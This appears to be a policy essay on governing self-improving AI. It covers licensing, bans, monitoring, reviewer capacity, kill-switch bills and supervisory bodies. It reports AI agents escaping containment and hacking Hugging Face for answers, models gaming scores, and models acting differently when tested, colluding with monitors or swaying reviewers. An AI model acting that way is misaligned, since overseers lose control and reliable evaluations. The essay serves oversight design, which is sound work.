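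*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was barely voluntary. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both are one person's analysis. Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, independently reached the same conclusion about licensing in June.

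Under ControlAI's scheme, a company could at least read the thresholds and the list of prohibited abilities. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

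These complaints are mostly about the lack of a law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would answer many of them. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The companies have not rejected the principle. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

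A better statute would still not cover self-improvement inside a company if it controlled only releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) make this point in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* about the summer's security incidents, which happened during research and testing with models that were not publicly available.

### The argument for banning first

Supporters of prohibition argue that a self-improving AI could advance faster than people can control it, that the harm could be irreversible, and that no accepted test shows that self-improvement is safe. They conclude that developers should have to prove safety before they start.

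An incident in July 2026 made loss of control easier to imagine. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of the proposed ban, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A system that updated itself every five hours would go through more than 60 versions in that time.

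People can lose control of self-improving AI without any explosion in ability, as long as changes arrive faster than anyone can check them. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, even though people still direct the work. This risk remains despite two fair objections. The agents in the OpenAI incident were not improving themselves, and OpenAI could fix the poor containment it exposed without giving up automated research. Epoch AI's results also suggest that a closed loop might stall.

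Irreversibility is harder to judge. An organisation cannot recall a released pathogen, or a copy of a model's weights that has reached someone else's computers. Inside a laboratory, though, the developer can keep earlier versions and restore them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would similarly require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Shutdown and restoration work only on copies the developer can still reach, so they offer the least protection when copies have spread beyond that reach, which is the case that worries supporters of a ban.

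Delay can also do irreversible harm. If automated research would have produced a cancer drug a year sooner, some patients will die during the year of waiting. Suppose a year's delay is sure to do 1 unit of harm and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The delay is worth it if the disaster would do more than 100 units of harm. But if the chance is still 2% at the end of the year, the delay has done harm without reducing the risk, and this is true however terrible the disaster would be. Supporters of a pause therefore have to explain what people would learn or build during it that would make a disaster less likely.

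Plenty of evidence supports the claim that no accepted test exists. OpenAI's own test put Sol below the company's threshold for self-improvement, even though Sol could post-train another model. Epoch AI's test became much less useful once newer models had probably seen the answer. MacCarthy and Beier say the underlying problem of getting models to behave as intended is technically unsolved.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, reply that companies can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their reply works for procedure, because an auditor can confirm that the agents ran on an isolated network and that a person approved each change. But the auditor still cannot confirm that the resulting model is safe, so the premise holds for the model, though it is weaker for the precautions around it.

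The most vulnerable part of the argument is its conclusion, that developers must prove safety first. If no accepted test exists, nobody can supply that proof, and a ban "until safety is shown" becomes permanent without its sponsors ever having to defend a permanent ban. Almost any new technology would have failed this requirement at first, because nobody yet knew how to test it.

Still, someone has to bear the burden, and the developer is the better candidate because it chose to create the risk, will earn the profits and holds the data. The leading companies have also accepted part of the principle. Sanders and Casar point out that Meta and OpenAI said last year that they would halt development of systems they could not make safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The remaining dispute is mostly over who decides when a system cannot be made safe. Casar observes that no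 other industry gets to decide this according to its own tolerance for risk.

A legislature that puts the burden on developers owes them an account of what would discharge it. Neither bill's summary contains one.

### Do officials know enough to set the standards?

Ball doubts that anyone in government could write that account. In his February 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he gave a conservative forecast that automated research could bring noticeably better models every month or two. He saw a real possibility of superintelligence within a few months to two years of such research beginning in earnest. He also conceded that the public relies mainly on faith in the laboratories. Yet he opposed mandatory standards for security, testing or explainability, because he did not believe officials could design any that would improve on current practice and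 thought they would probably make it worse.

Part of the argument is about timing, because what a standard can achieve will change as AI improves, and what it should require will change with better understanding. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, which discusses Ball's later essay, suggests that a safety standard could be obsolete within two or three months. Wiblin says Ball had earlier warned that heavy-handed regulation could lock in poor arrangements.

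Suppose that in January 2025 a regulator had required an engineer to approve every piece of AI-written code. Claude then wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so the rule would have been sensible and easy to follow. By May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of a much larger volume. The company would have had to either let code wait in a long queue or have engineers approve it without properly reviewing it. In the second case, it could still have shown inspectors a perfect record of human review, which would have made the process look safer than it was.

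Events in June 2026 also support Ball's view. Officials had gained real power over the release of models but, by his account, could not tell companies how to satisfy them.

Ball instead proposes that independent private organisations check whether laboratories follow their own published safety plans, much as auditors check a company's accounts. He estimated that financial audits cost listed companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. In his June version, the government would certify the auditors, who would also examine how each laboratory governs its self-improvement loops. The proposal builds on *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argued that frontier rules should cover large developers instead of particular models. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that would be audited, but he published the February argument before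 joining, and it should be judged on its merits.

Unlike his objection, his remedy depends on the company's plan being sound, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed it. In Sol's case, the auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI applied its threshold correctly, but would have had no reason to ask whether the threshold was too high.

Ball wants to postpone the rules until people know more, but his critics reply that the activity should wait instead. If neither officials nor the company can tell a safe loop from a dangerous one, nobody has grounds for letting it run, just as an engineer who cannot work out whether a bridge will hold does not open it to traffic. A ban also requires less expertise than a licence, because the authority only has to recognise the activity, without judging how safe it is.

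Self-improving AI is hard to recognise, however. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is wary of new regulation in general, but the question is a good one, and ControlAI's rule answers it so broadly that much of today's AI development would have to stop. People also learn nothing just by waiting. Epoch AI caught models fishing for lucky scores only because it let them try to do research, and a ban on all automated research would cut off that kind of evidence.

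The reply is therefore convincing only for a narrow ban. Researchers can study most parts of the loop separately, with people deciding what to adopt, so they would lose little knowledge if large developers were temporarily banned from running the whole loop unattended. They would lose much more under a pause on all advanced AI. Ball's objection is strongest against detailed technical standards with fixed numbers, and much weaker against a rule that makes the company propose its own evidence and convince a sceptical authority.

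### What evidence could satisfy a licensing authority?

A good track record would not be enough. If a loop has run *n* rounds without a disaster, the authority can be 95% confident only that the chance of a disaster in each round is below about 3/*n*. To show that the chance is below one in a million, the company would need three million clean rounds, which would take about 1,700 years at five hours a round. Running many loops at once would be quicker but would multiply the exposure to the risk. The calculation also assumes that every round carries the same risk, which is untrue of a system that is changing its own abilities.

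Saparning proposes a formal rule under which an authority would score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well its behaviour matches human goals), effects on third parties, control and auditability. The authority would approve a system only if every score reached a minimum, so a high score for auditability could not make up for a control score below the minimum. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the minimum. If the minimum for control were 80, a system that scored 84 with a margin of 6 would fail, because its true score might be 78.

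The rule is sound, but it depends on valid scores, and there is no accepted way to measure alignment. It also needs correcting, because Saparning defines risk as expected harm yet requires a high score for approval. A tamper-proof certificate preserves the evidence but doesn't make it any better. Because the scheme authorises deployment for a particular use, a company that kept its system in the laboratory might never need a certificate.

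An authority could get better evidence about the conditions under which a loop runs. Suppose a company applied to run ten rounds on 1,000 chips with no internet connection. It would keep an untouched copy of the starting version, and after the tenth round it would stop the loop until a person decided whether to continue. The company could hire outside specialists to try to break out of the test environment, and hold unannounced drills to show that staff can halt the loop within minutes.

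The authority could also test its reviewers by hiding 50 harmful changes among the loop's proposals. If the reviewers caught all 50, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 6% of changes like those. That estimate may not hold for a model's own changes, because a capable model might hide a harmful change better than the people who planted the 50.

The company should also have to predict, before each batch, how much the system will improve. A result far above the prediction would suspend the licence even if nothing had gone wrong, because the company would have shown that it did not understand its own loop. If several batches went as predicted, the authority could allow longer ones. Ball's objection has less force here because judging whether the company's predictions came true takes less skill than inventing a technical standard. Lorica thinks a related proposal, under which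 laboratories would evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, is more practical than a ban, but asks who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

For now, an authority should refuse an open-ended licence for a loop that sets its own tests, adopts its own changes and has no limit on its rounds, because none of this evidence would justify one. Under Khanna's plan, the agency could approve the limited version once safeguards existed, but ControlAI's rule would forbid both versions.

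## Supervising a system while it is learning

A licence for ten rounds of self-improvement is based on evidence about the system before the first round. Someone therefore has to monitor the system during each round, as well as any product that keeps learning after release.

### What inspectors miss between visits

Most inspection happens at intervals, on the assumption that little will have changed between visits.

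Suppose an inspector tests an AI product every 90 days, and the product updates every five hours, as Composer does. The inspector then tests one of every 432 versions. If an update introduces a fault and a later update happens to remove it three days later, the chance that a visit falls between the two is 3 in 90, or about 3%. The inspector will eventually find a fault that persists, but on average it will have been in use for 45 days. Surprise visits would make it harder for the company to prepare, but they wouldn't improve either figure.

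The way a company works can change just as fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An inspector's report from the spring would have described a company where people led nearly all the research. Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Governance Falls Behind*, draws a contrast with the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints stayed the same while NASA debated what the evidence about them meant.

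Continuous supervision would give an authority a constant flow of records, automatic tests of every version, and the means to stop the system at any time. It would also let the authority compare versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that judging whether improvement is sustained requires evaluating successor systems over time.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, found no methods for demonstrating that a training loop is not improving itself past a given threshold. So for now, a supervisor would do better to concentrate on what it can check, such as which changes the system made, who approved them and whether a stop order works.

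### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has published a detailed plan for supervising recursive self-improvement, *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). It explains that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, that it moves at a pace they can follow, and that someone is accountable for it. Self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions. Ginns, Preston and Murray still plan for it because a moratorium would need every leading developer to agree, and they don't expect that to happen.

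Under the plan, an AI system doing research would work in a closed environment and could act on the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway would be ordinary digital infrastructure with no AI model in it. It would allow only operations that people had approved in advance, record each one, and be able to stop the work immediately.

Before a project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. An agent can go ahead at full speed with a small experiment that changes the order of the training data. Before changing the scoring that will train the next model, or the tests that model will have to pass, someone must submit a written case to human reviewers, who decide whether to allow the change.

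| Step | Who decides | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action | The AI system, within operations people have approved | The company's AI monitor checks every action; an outside monitor checks samples |
| Change that is hard to reverse | People, on a written case | Both monitors |
| Freezing a run | Any of the monitoring systems | None needed |
| Lifting a freeze | A person on the external review panel | Nobody inside the company can do it |
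| Creating or promoting a successor model | People, every time | The records and both monitors |

The outside monitor would be an AI model from a different provider. It would report to an independent review panel, and the panel to a government body, without having to go through the company's board. A rival's model would therefore read some of the company's most valuable research, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to be willing or legally obliged to allow this. A law could make this easier to accept by requiring the outside model to run on isolated computers, so that its reports reached the panel but not the model's maker.

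The gateway writes the records, so the proposal does not rely on the AI system's account of its own work, and a copy of the records stays outside the company. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from formal results about self-modifying programs. It argues that the human veto and the audit must be placed where the system cannot rewrite them, since a safeguard it can rewrite is only another part of the program. This is a good argument about where to put the controls, but it doesn't establish that the people operating them will make good decisions.

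Outside records would also protect the authority from the company. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped midway through METR's assessment, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A compulsory scheme would not let the company narrow an inspection once it had begun.

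Letting monitors freeze a run without waiting for a person could save hours. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The drawback of automatic freezes is false alarms. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. If monitors wrongly froze one in a thousand of them each day, the panel would have 30 freezes to examine. If each took two hours, the panel would need ten people working on cases for six hours a day. If monitors wrongly froze one in a hundred, it would need 100 people, and the company would have a strong argument for making the monitors less sensitive.

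Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in real experiments. It stopped three of them before they took effect, but not the other two. An exercise like this can show where a structure lacks a barrier, but it can't measure how often a tired reviewer or a faulty monitor would let something through.

Sorting actions into tiers looks like the weakest part, because the researchers who do it may want the project to move quickly. Tiers also apply to one action at a time, so small permitted changes can still add up to a different system. An agent like Weco's AIDE², which rewrites the code around a model, might never produce a successor model that would need a human decision. An authority could require a new decision whenever a system's measured performance has risen by a set amount since the last decision.

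The law could also reserve some decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates, including approving a large training run, deploying a model inside the company and weakening oversight of agents. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions", but has not specified which.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers needed each day is the number of daily AI work sessions, times the share a person must review, times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes one reviewer can spend reading in a day.

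Pistillo and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough estimate of how much human review agent transcripts get at Anthropic. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did in a session) a week. This is one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week. If each takes ten minutes, that is a little over eight hours, or about one working day for one person.

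Suppose people had to read everything the monitors flagged. If the monitors flagged 0.14% of 10 million daily sessions, reviewers would have 14,000 cases a day. If each took ten minutes and a reviewer could concentrate for six hours a day, the company would need 389 reviewers on duty, and about 545 on the payroll to cover weekends.

| Case | Sessions a day | Share read by people | Minutes per case | Reviewers on duty |
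|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present volume, every flag read | 10 million | 0.14% | 10 | 389 |
| Ten times the work | 100 million | 0.14% | 10 | 3,889 |
| Ten times the work, faster reading | 100 million | 0.14% | 1 | 389 |
| Ten times the work, stricter filter | 100 million | 0.014% | 10 | 389 |

A large AI company could afford 545 reviewers, but it would struggle to find enough people who understood the research to keep nearly 4,000 on duty. The number needed may also rise quickly. According to Ginns and colleagues, OpenAI's agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. A company that kept the same staff would have to give each case a minute, which is too little time to read it well, or let software dismiss nine-tenths of the flagged cases that people used to read.

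The Centre's plan reduces the load by asking people to decide only on steps that are hard to reverse. If one in 100,000 of 10 million daily actions were hard to reverse, people would have 100 written cases to review each day. At an hour per case, that would take about 17 reviewers, or 170 after tenfold growth. A more cautious threshold that sent one action in 1,000 to people would require almost 1,700 reviewers before any growth. Human sign-off is therefore practical only if the list of decisions reserved for people stays short.

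Averages also hide emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people handled 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. A company could move staff to the task, but an agent that was still running could cause more flags in the meantime. They suggest that companies report how much time passes between an agent's action and the problem being dealt with. The government could then see from a sudden increase that reviewers were no longer keeping up.

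### Will reviewers approve by habit?

Even with enough reviewers, harmful proposals may be so rare that the reviewers stop looking for them. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves all of them unread will be right 99.9% of the time and will look productive. Commercial pressure also discourages careful review. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and careful reading visibly adds to that wait.

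AI systems can also sway their reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The written case for a change carries this risk if the AI system proposing the change also writes the case. An authority could require a different model or a person to write an opposing case.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a critical threshold of human understanding below which oversight becomes empty. According to the paper, nobody in highly automated development verifies that people understand the steps they supervise. A regulator could check this fairly easily by picking ten approvals from the past month and asking each person who signed to explain, without AI help, what the change did and what would have made them refuse it. Someone who had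 reviewed the change for only a few seconds would struggle to answer.

A licensing authority could test reviewers by planting harmful changes for them to catch, and other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to measure how often screeners notice them, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the examiner knows. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors similarly by planting faults in records of real agent activity. But nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate this human review extensively.

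The test should cover the whole chain of supervision. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of planted faults, an automatic filter passes 80% of those to a person, and the person recognises 75% of the ones they see. Each rate looks respectable alone, but the whole chain catches only 54% of the planted faults. The rate in ordinary use may be even lower, because people tend to be more careful when they suspect a test.

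The objection is strong when people approve thousands of small steps, but much weaker when they make a few major decisions with time to think. It's also a reason to track how often reviewers refuse changes. If a company's reviewers have approved 5,000 changes in a row, including several that the authority planted, their signatures shouldn't count as human control.

### Monitors with the same faults as the system they watch

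AI monitors are necessary at this volume, and the best monitor is often a model similar to the one it watches. Ginns and colleagues would use a model from the same provider to check every action because only a model with similar capabilities could do it. They accept that this monitor may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so they would add another from a different provider.

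Adding an outside monitor to the company's own helps more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If the outside monitor misses half of what the company's monitor missed, 5% will. Models from different companies may well have related weaknesses, since they learn from much of the same public text. An authority should therefore measure how often both monitors miss the same planted fault, rather than multiply their individual error rates.

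Testing a monitor before deployment isn't enough either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some activity may also reach no monitor, since Anthropic's figures are for its "most-used internal platform" and OpenAI says it monitors models in most settings.

AI monitors are still useful despite this objection. A monitor that catches most mistakes saves people a great deal of reading, and one with blind spots can do little harm if it can only stop things. A monitor becomes dangerous when its approval replaces a human decision. The gateway helps because it can enforce a stop without relying on any model's judgement, and because a monitor cannot lift a freeze.

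### Who may shut down a model

The Centre's panel would decide when a frozen research run could resume. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals mainly with models that companies already offer to customers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

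The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

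Only the Secretary of Homeland Security could give an emergency order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, even if the secretary never answered it, and a company that defied the order would face daily fines.

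Lieu describes the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The milder measures include slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one ability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The text is weaker, since the secretary need only consider requiring companies to be able to respond in these graded ways. However, an emergency order must be proportionate.

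Returning to an earlier version is especially useful for a system that learns, because it removes harmful behavior the system has picked up without taking the product away from everyone. But the bill requires a company to preserve the model's weights only after an order arrives. If a product updates every five hours and the company takes the full 15 days to report an incident, the version responsible may have been overwritten long before then. The duty to keep old versions should therefore begin at release. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year's versions would take up about 350 terabytes, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to store.

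The secretary can act only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, but the definition of an incident doesn't require harm, so the secretary could act before any occurs. Incidents include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing an ability from a monitor, and pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. Read literally, the last of these would cover Composer when it learned to ask questions to avoid a bad score. A proportionate response would be to let Cursor fix the reward, as it did.

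The bill has a more serious gap in how it treats research inside companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems offered to third parties. The July breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that a test ends when a model leaves its controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as requiring such an environment. That argument would not help if the bill did not cover the model. A company could therefore run a self-improvement loop on unreleased models, and the secretary would have no power to stop it.

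*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, but at the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. The bill would come closer to the supervision that self-improving AI needs if it also covered models in internal use and incidents that begin in a test but affect outsiders.

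### Supervision and the privacy of users

Monitoring a company's own research agents raises few privacy concerns beyond those about its staff and trade secrets. The concerns are greater if, as Wilf-Townsend expects, continual learning gives each user their own model. Such a model might learn from someone's medical questions or quarrels with a relative, and its weights or stored notes could retain traces of them, so inspecting it could reveal intimate details of that person's life.

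The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to suspend any account or user that it or the secretary identified as a risk, even for something as minor as a breach of the terms of service. Someone would have to monitor users to identify these risks. An emergency order would also require the company to preserve telemetry, the technical record of how people used the system. The bill exempts the information that companies submit from public disclosure. This protects users from publicity, but it would also make it harder for the public to learn how often the government had asked about individuals.

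A supervisor can learn a lot without reading conversations. The company could put the same 200 test questions to a temporary copy of each personal model, check whether it still refuses dangerous requests, delete the copy and report only whether it passed. Testing a random 10,000 models would be enough to estimate how common a fault was. If 1% failed, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. If an update was weakening safeguards across the service, the supervisor would find out and could order the company to correct it, without knowing any user's name.

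Testing a sample of copies would probably miss the one that had learned something exceptionally dangerous. Testing every copy takes more computing, but nobody would have to read a conversation. If a copy failed, the company could automatically restore its last safe version. Investigators who wanted to know what the user had been teaching it should need a court's permission, as they would to search the user's home.

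## Who would do the supervising

No American agency has a clear legal power to freeze a research run at an AI company, and the organisations that understand the work best mostly see what the companies agree to show them. The heads of the leading companies disagree about how to fill the gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block a model's release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body would review models before release, voluntarily at first, and passing the review could later become a condition of selling the model. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international forum.

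Most proposals for a national supervisor fit one of four designs.

| Design | Power over companies | Independence | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency or department | Can refuse permission or stop work, if the law says so | Depends on who can dismiss its head | Must recruit from nothing | High at the start, mostly public |
| Existing technical institute with more authority | Today, mostly testing by agreement | Part of a government department | Already tests frontier models | Lower, because the staff and tools exist |
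| European product-safety network | Can demand information and take products off the market | Public authorities, plus assessors whom manufacturers pay | Varies between countries | Split between governments and companies |
| Private auditors under public oversight | Can report but not stop | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Can hire quickly at market salaries | Mostly falls on companies |

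### A new agency or a stronger institute

Khanna's planned agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would issue licences, audit the companies' models, and set standards for test environments and kill switches, Stan reports. Sanders and Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would take scientific and technical advice from a new board, according to Roll Call.

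Either plan would let the people who find a problem also order the company to fix it, but building an agency takes time. Under a conditional ban or a pause, companies could not do the work while the agency was hiring, and they would press for an early opening whether or not the staff were ready. The president can also dismiss the secretary who runs a department, perhaps over a decision that a favoured company disliked.

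CAISI, the federal testing body, already exists inside the Commerce Department, but it is small. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. The largest developers would have to report incidents to CAISI. The forum essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* fairly calls the draft a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill.

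Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but it wouldn't protect the director from the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June with about 90 minutes' notice, so a company could reasonably wonder whether a bad test result reflected the model or the company's standing in Washington. Published criteria and a fixed term for the director would help.

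Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, also relies on companies' consent. ControlAI's plan would make it a regulator. Developers now show the institute unreleased models partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If it could, their lawyers would check everything first. A law that gives the institute the power to punish developers should therefore require them to give it access at the same time, or it could end up knowing less than it does now.

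The European Union has gone furthest in giving its authorities legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them do work other than supervision, such as promoting AI. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and notified bodies assess some products before sale.

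This network is better suited to supervising the credit-scoring system than recursive self-improvement. A national authority can examine a lender's software because it is on the market. But the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could run a self-improvement loop on unreleased models for months before the AI Office had a clear right to intervene. The network's slow start is also a warning, as Europe postponed its high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready.

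### Inspectors who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), its evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for both companies.

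The case for placing supervisors inside the company is strongest for self-improving AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version is not enough. A model may do its worst damage during internal use, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

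Commercial pressure is a fourth reason. Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), points out that companies want to launch fast, so any check required before release is likely to be rushed. She would instead assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. A resident team could do this without delaying a launch, and could also examine models the company never intends to release.

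Nuclear power offers a working precedent in the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at power plants for decades. They can walk through the plant, watch repairs and question operators, but they work for the commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. The commission limits how long an inspector stays at one site, normally to seven years, so that inspectors don't become too friendly with the staff. Two or three people can get to know a reactor well because it changes slowly. An AI company's agents may run millions of sessions a day, so resident inspectors there would spend less time watching work and more time testing whether the company's own controls catch the problems they should.

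Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. His evaluators would have less power than bank examiners, according to Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) ("Anthropic proposes 'bank-style supervision'; expert: evaluators have no power to halt AI"). Resident bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks they would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

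Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, confirms in the same article that evaluators have no veto, but says they can force a company to make an informed decision. This has some value because if METR warns Anthropic in writing about a loop and Anthropic runs it anyway, nobody at Anthropic can later claim they didn't know.

Legal power isn't enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI law could reduce this risk by attaching consequences to particular findings. For example, if a resident inspector discovered that the shutdown mechanism didn't work, the law could automatically suspend the company's permission to run a self-improvement loop until the mechanism worked.

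Khanna's plan comes closer to bank supervision, because independent auditors would sit inside every frontier lab and report straight to the licensing agency. Meanwhile, the voluntary version has moved ahead. On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In October, METR began its employee-like access to Anthropic. By November, Amodei, whose company leads the voluntary effort, had included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

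### Dean Ball's case for private verification

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but has no mechanism for checking that they do. Ball, writing for Hyperdimensional, thinks this is roughly like requiring Walmart to publish its income if auditors didn't exist. The company could comply by publishing a number, and investors couldn't tell whether it was true.

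Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a campaign group called The Midas Project alleged on X that the company had broken California's SB 53. People argued online about what OpenAI's safety plan meant, because the plan was ambiguous, as such plans tend to be, and no trusted institution could settle the question.

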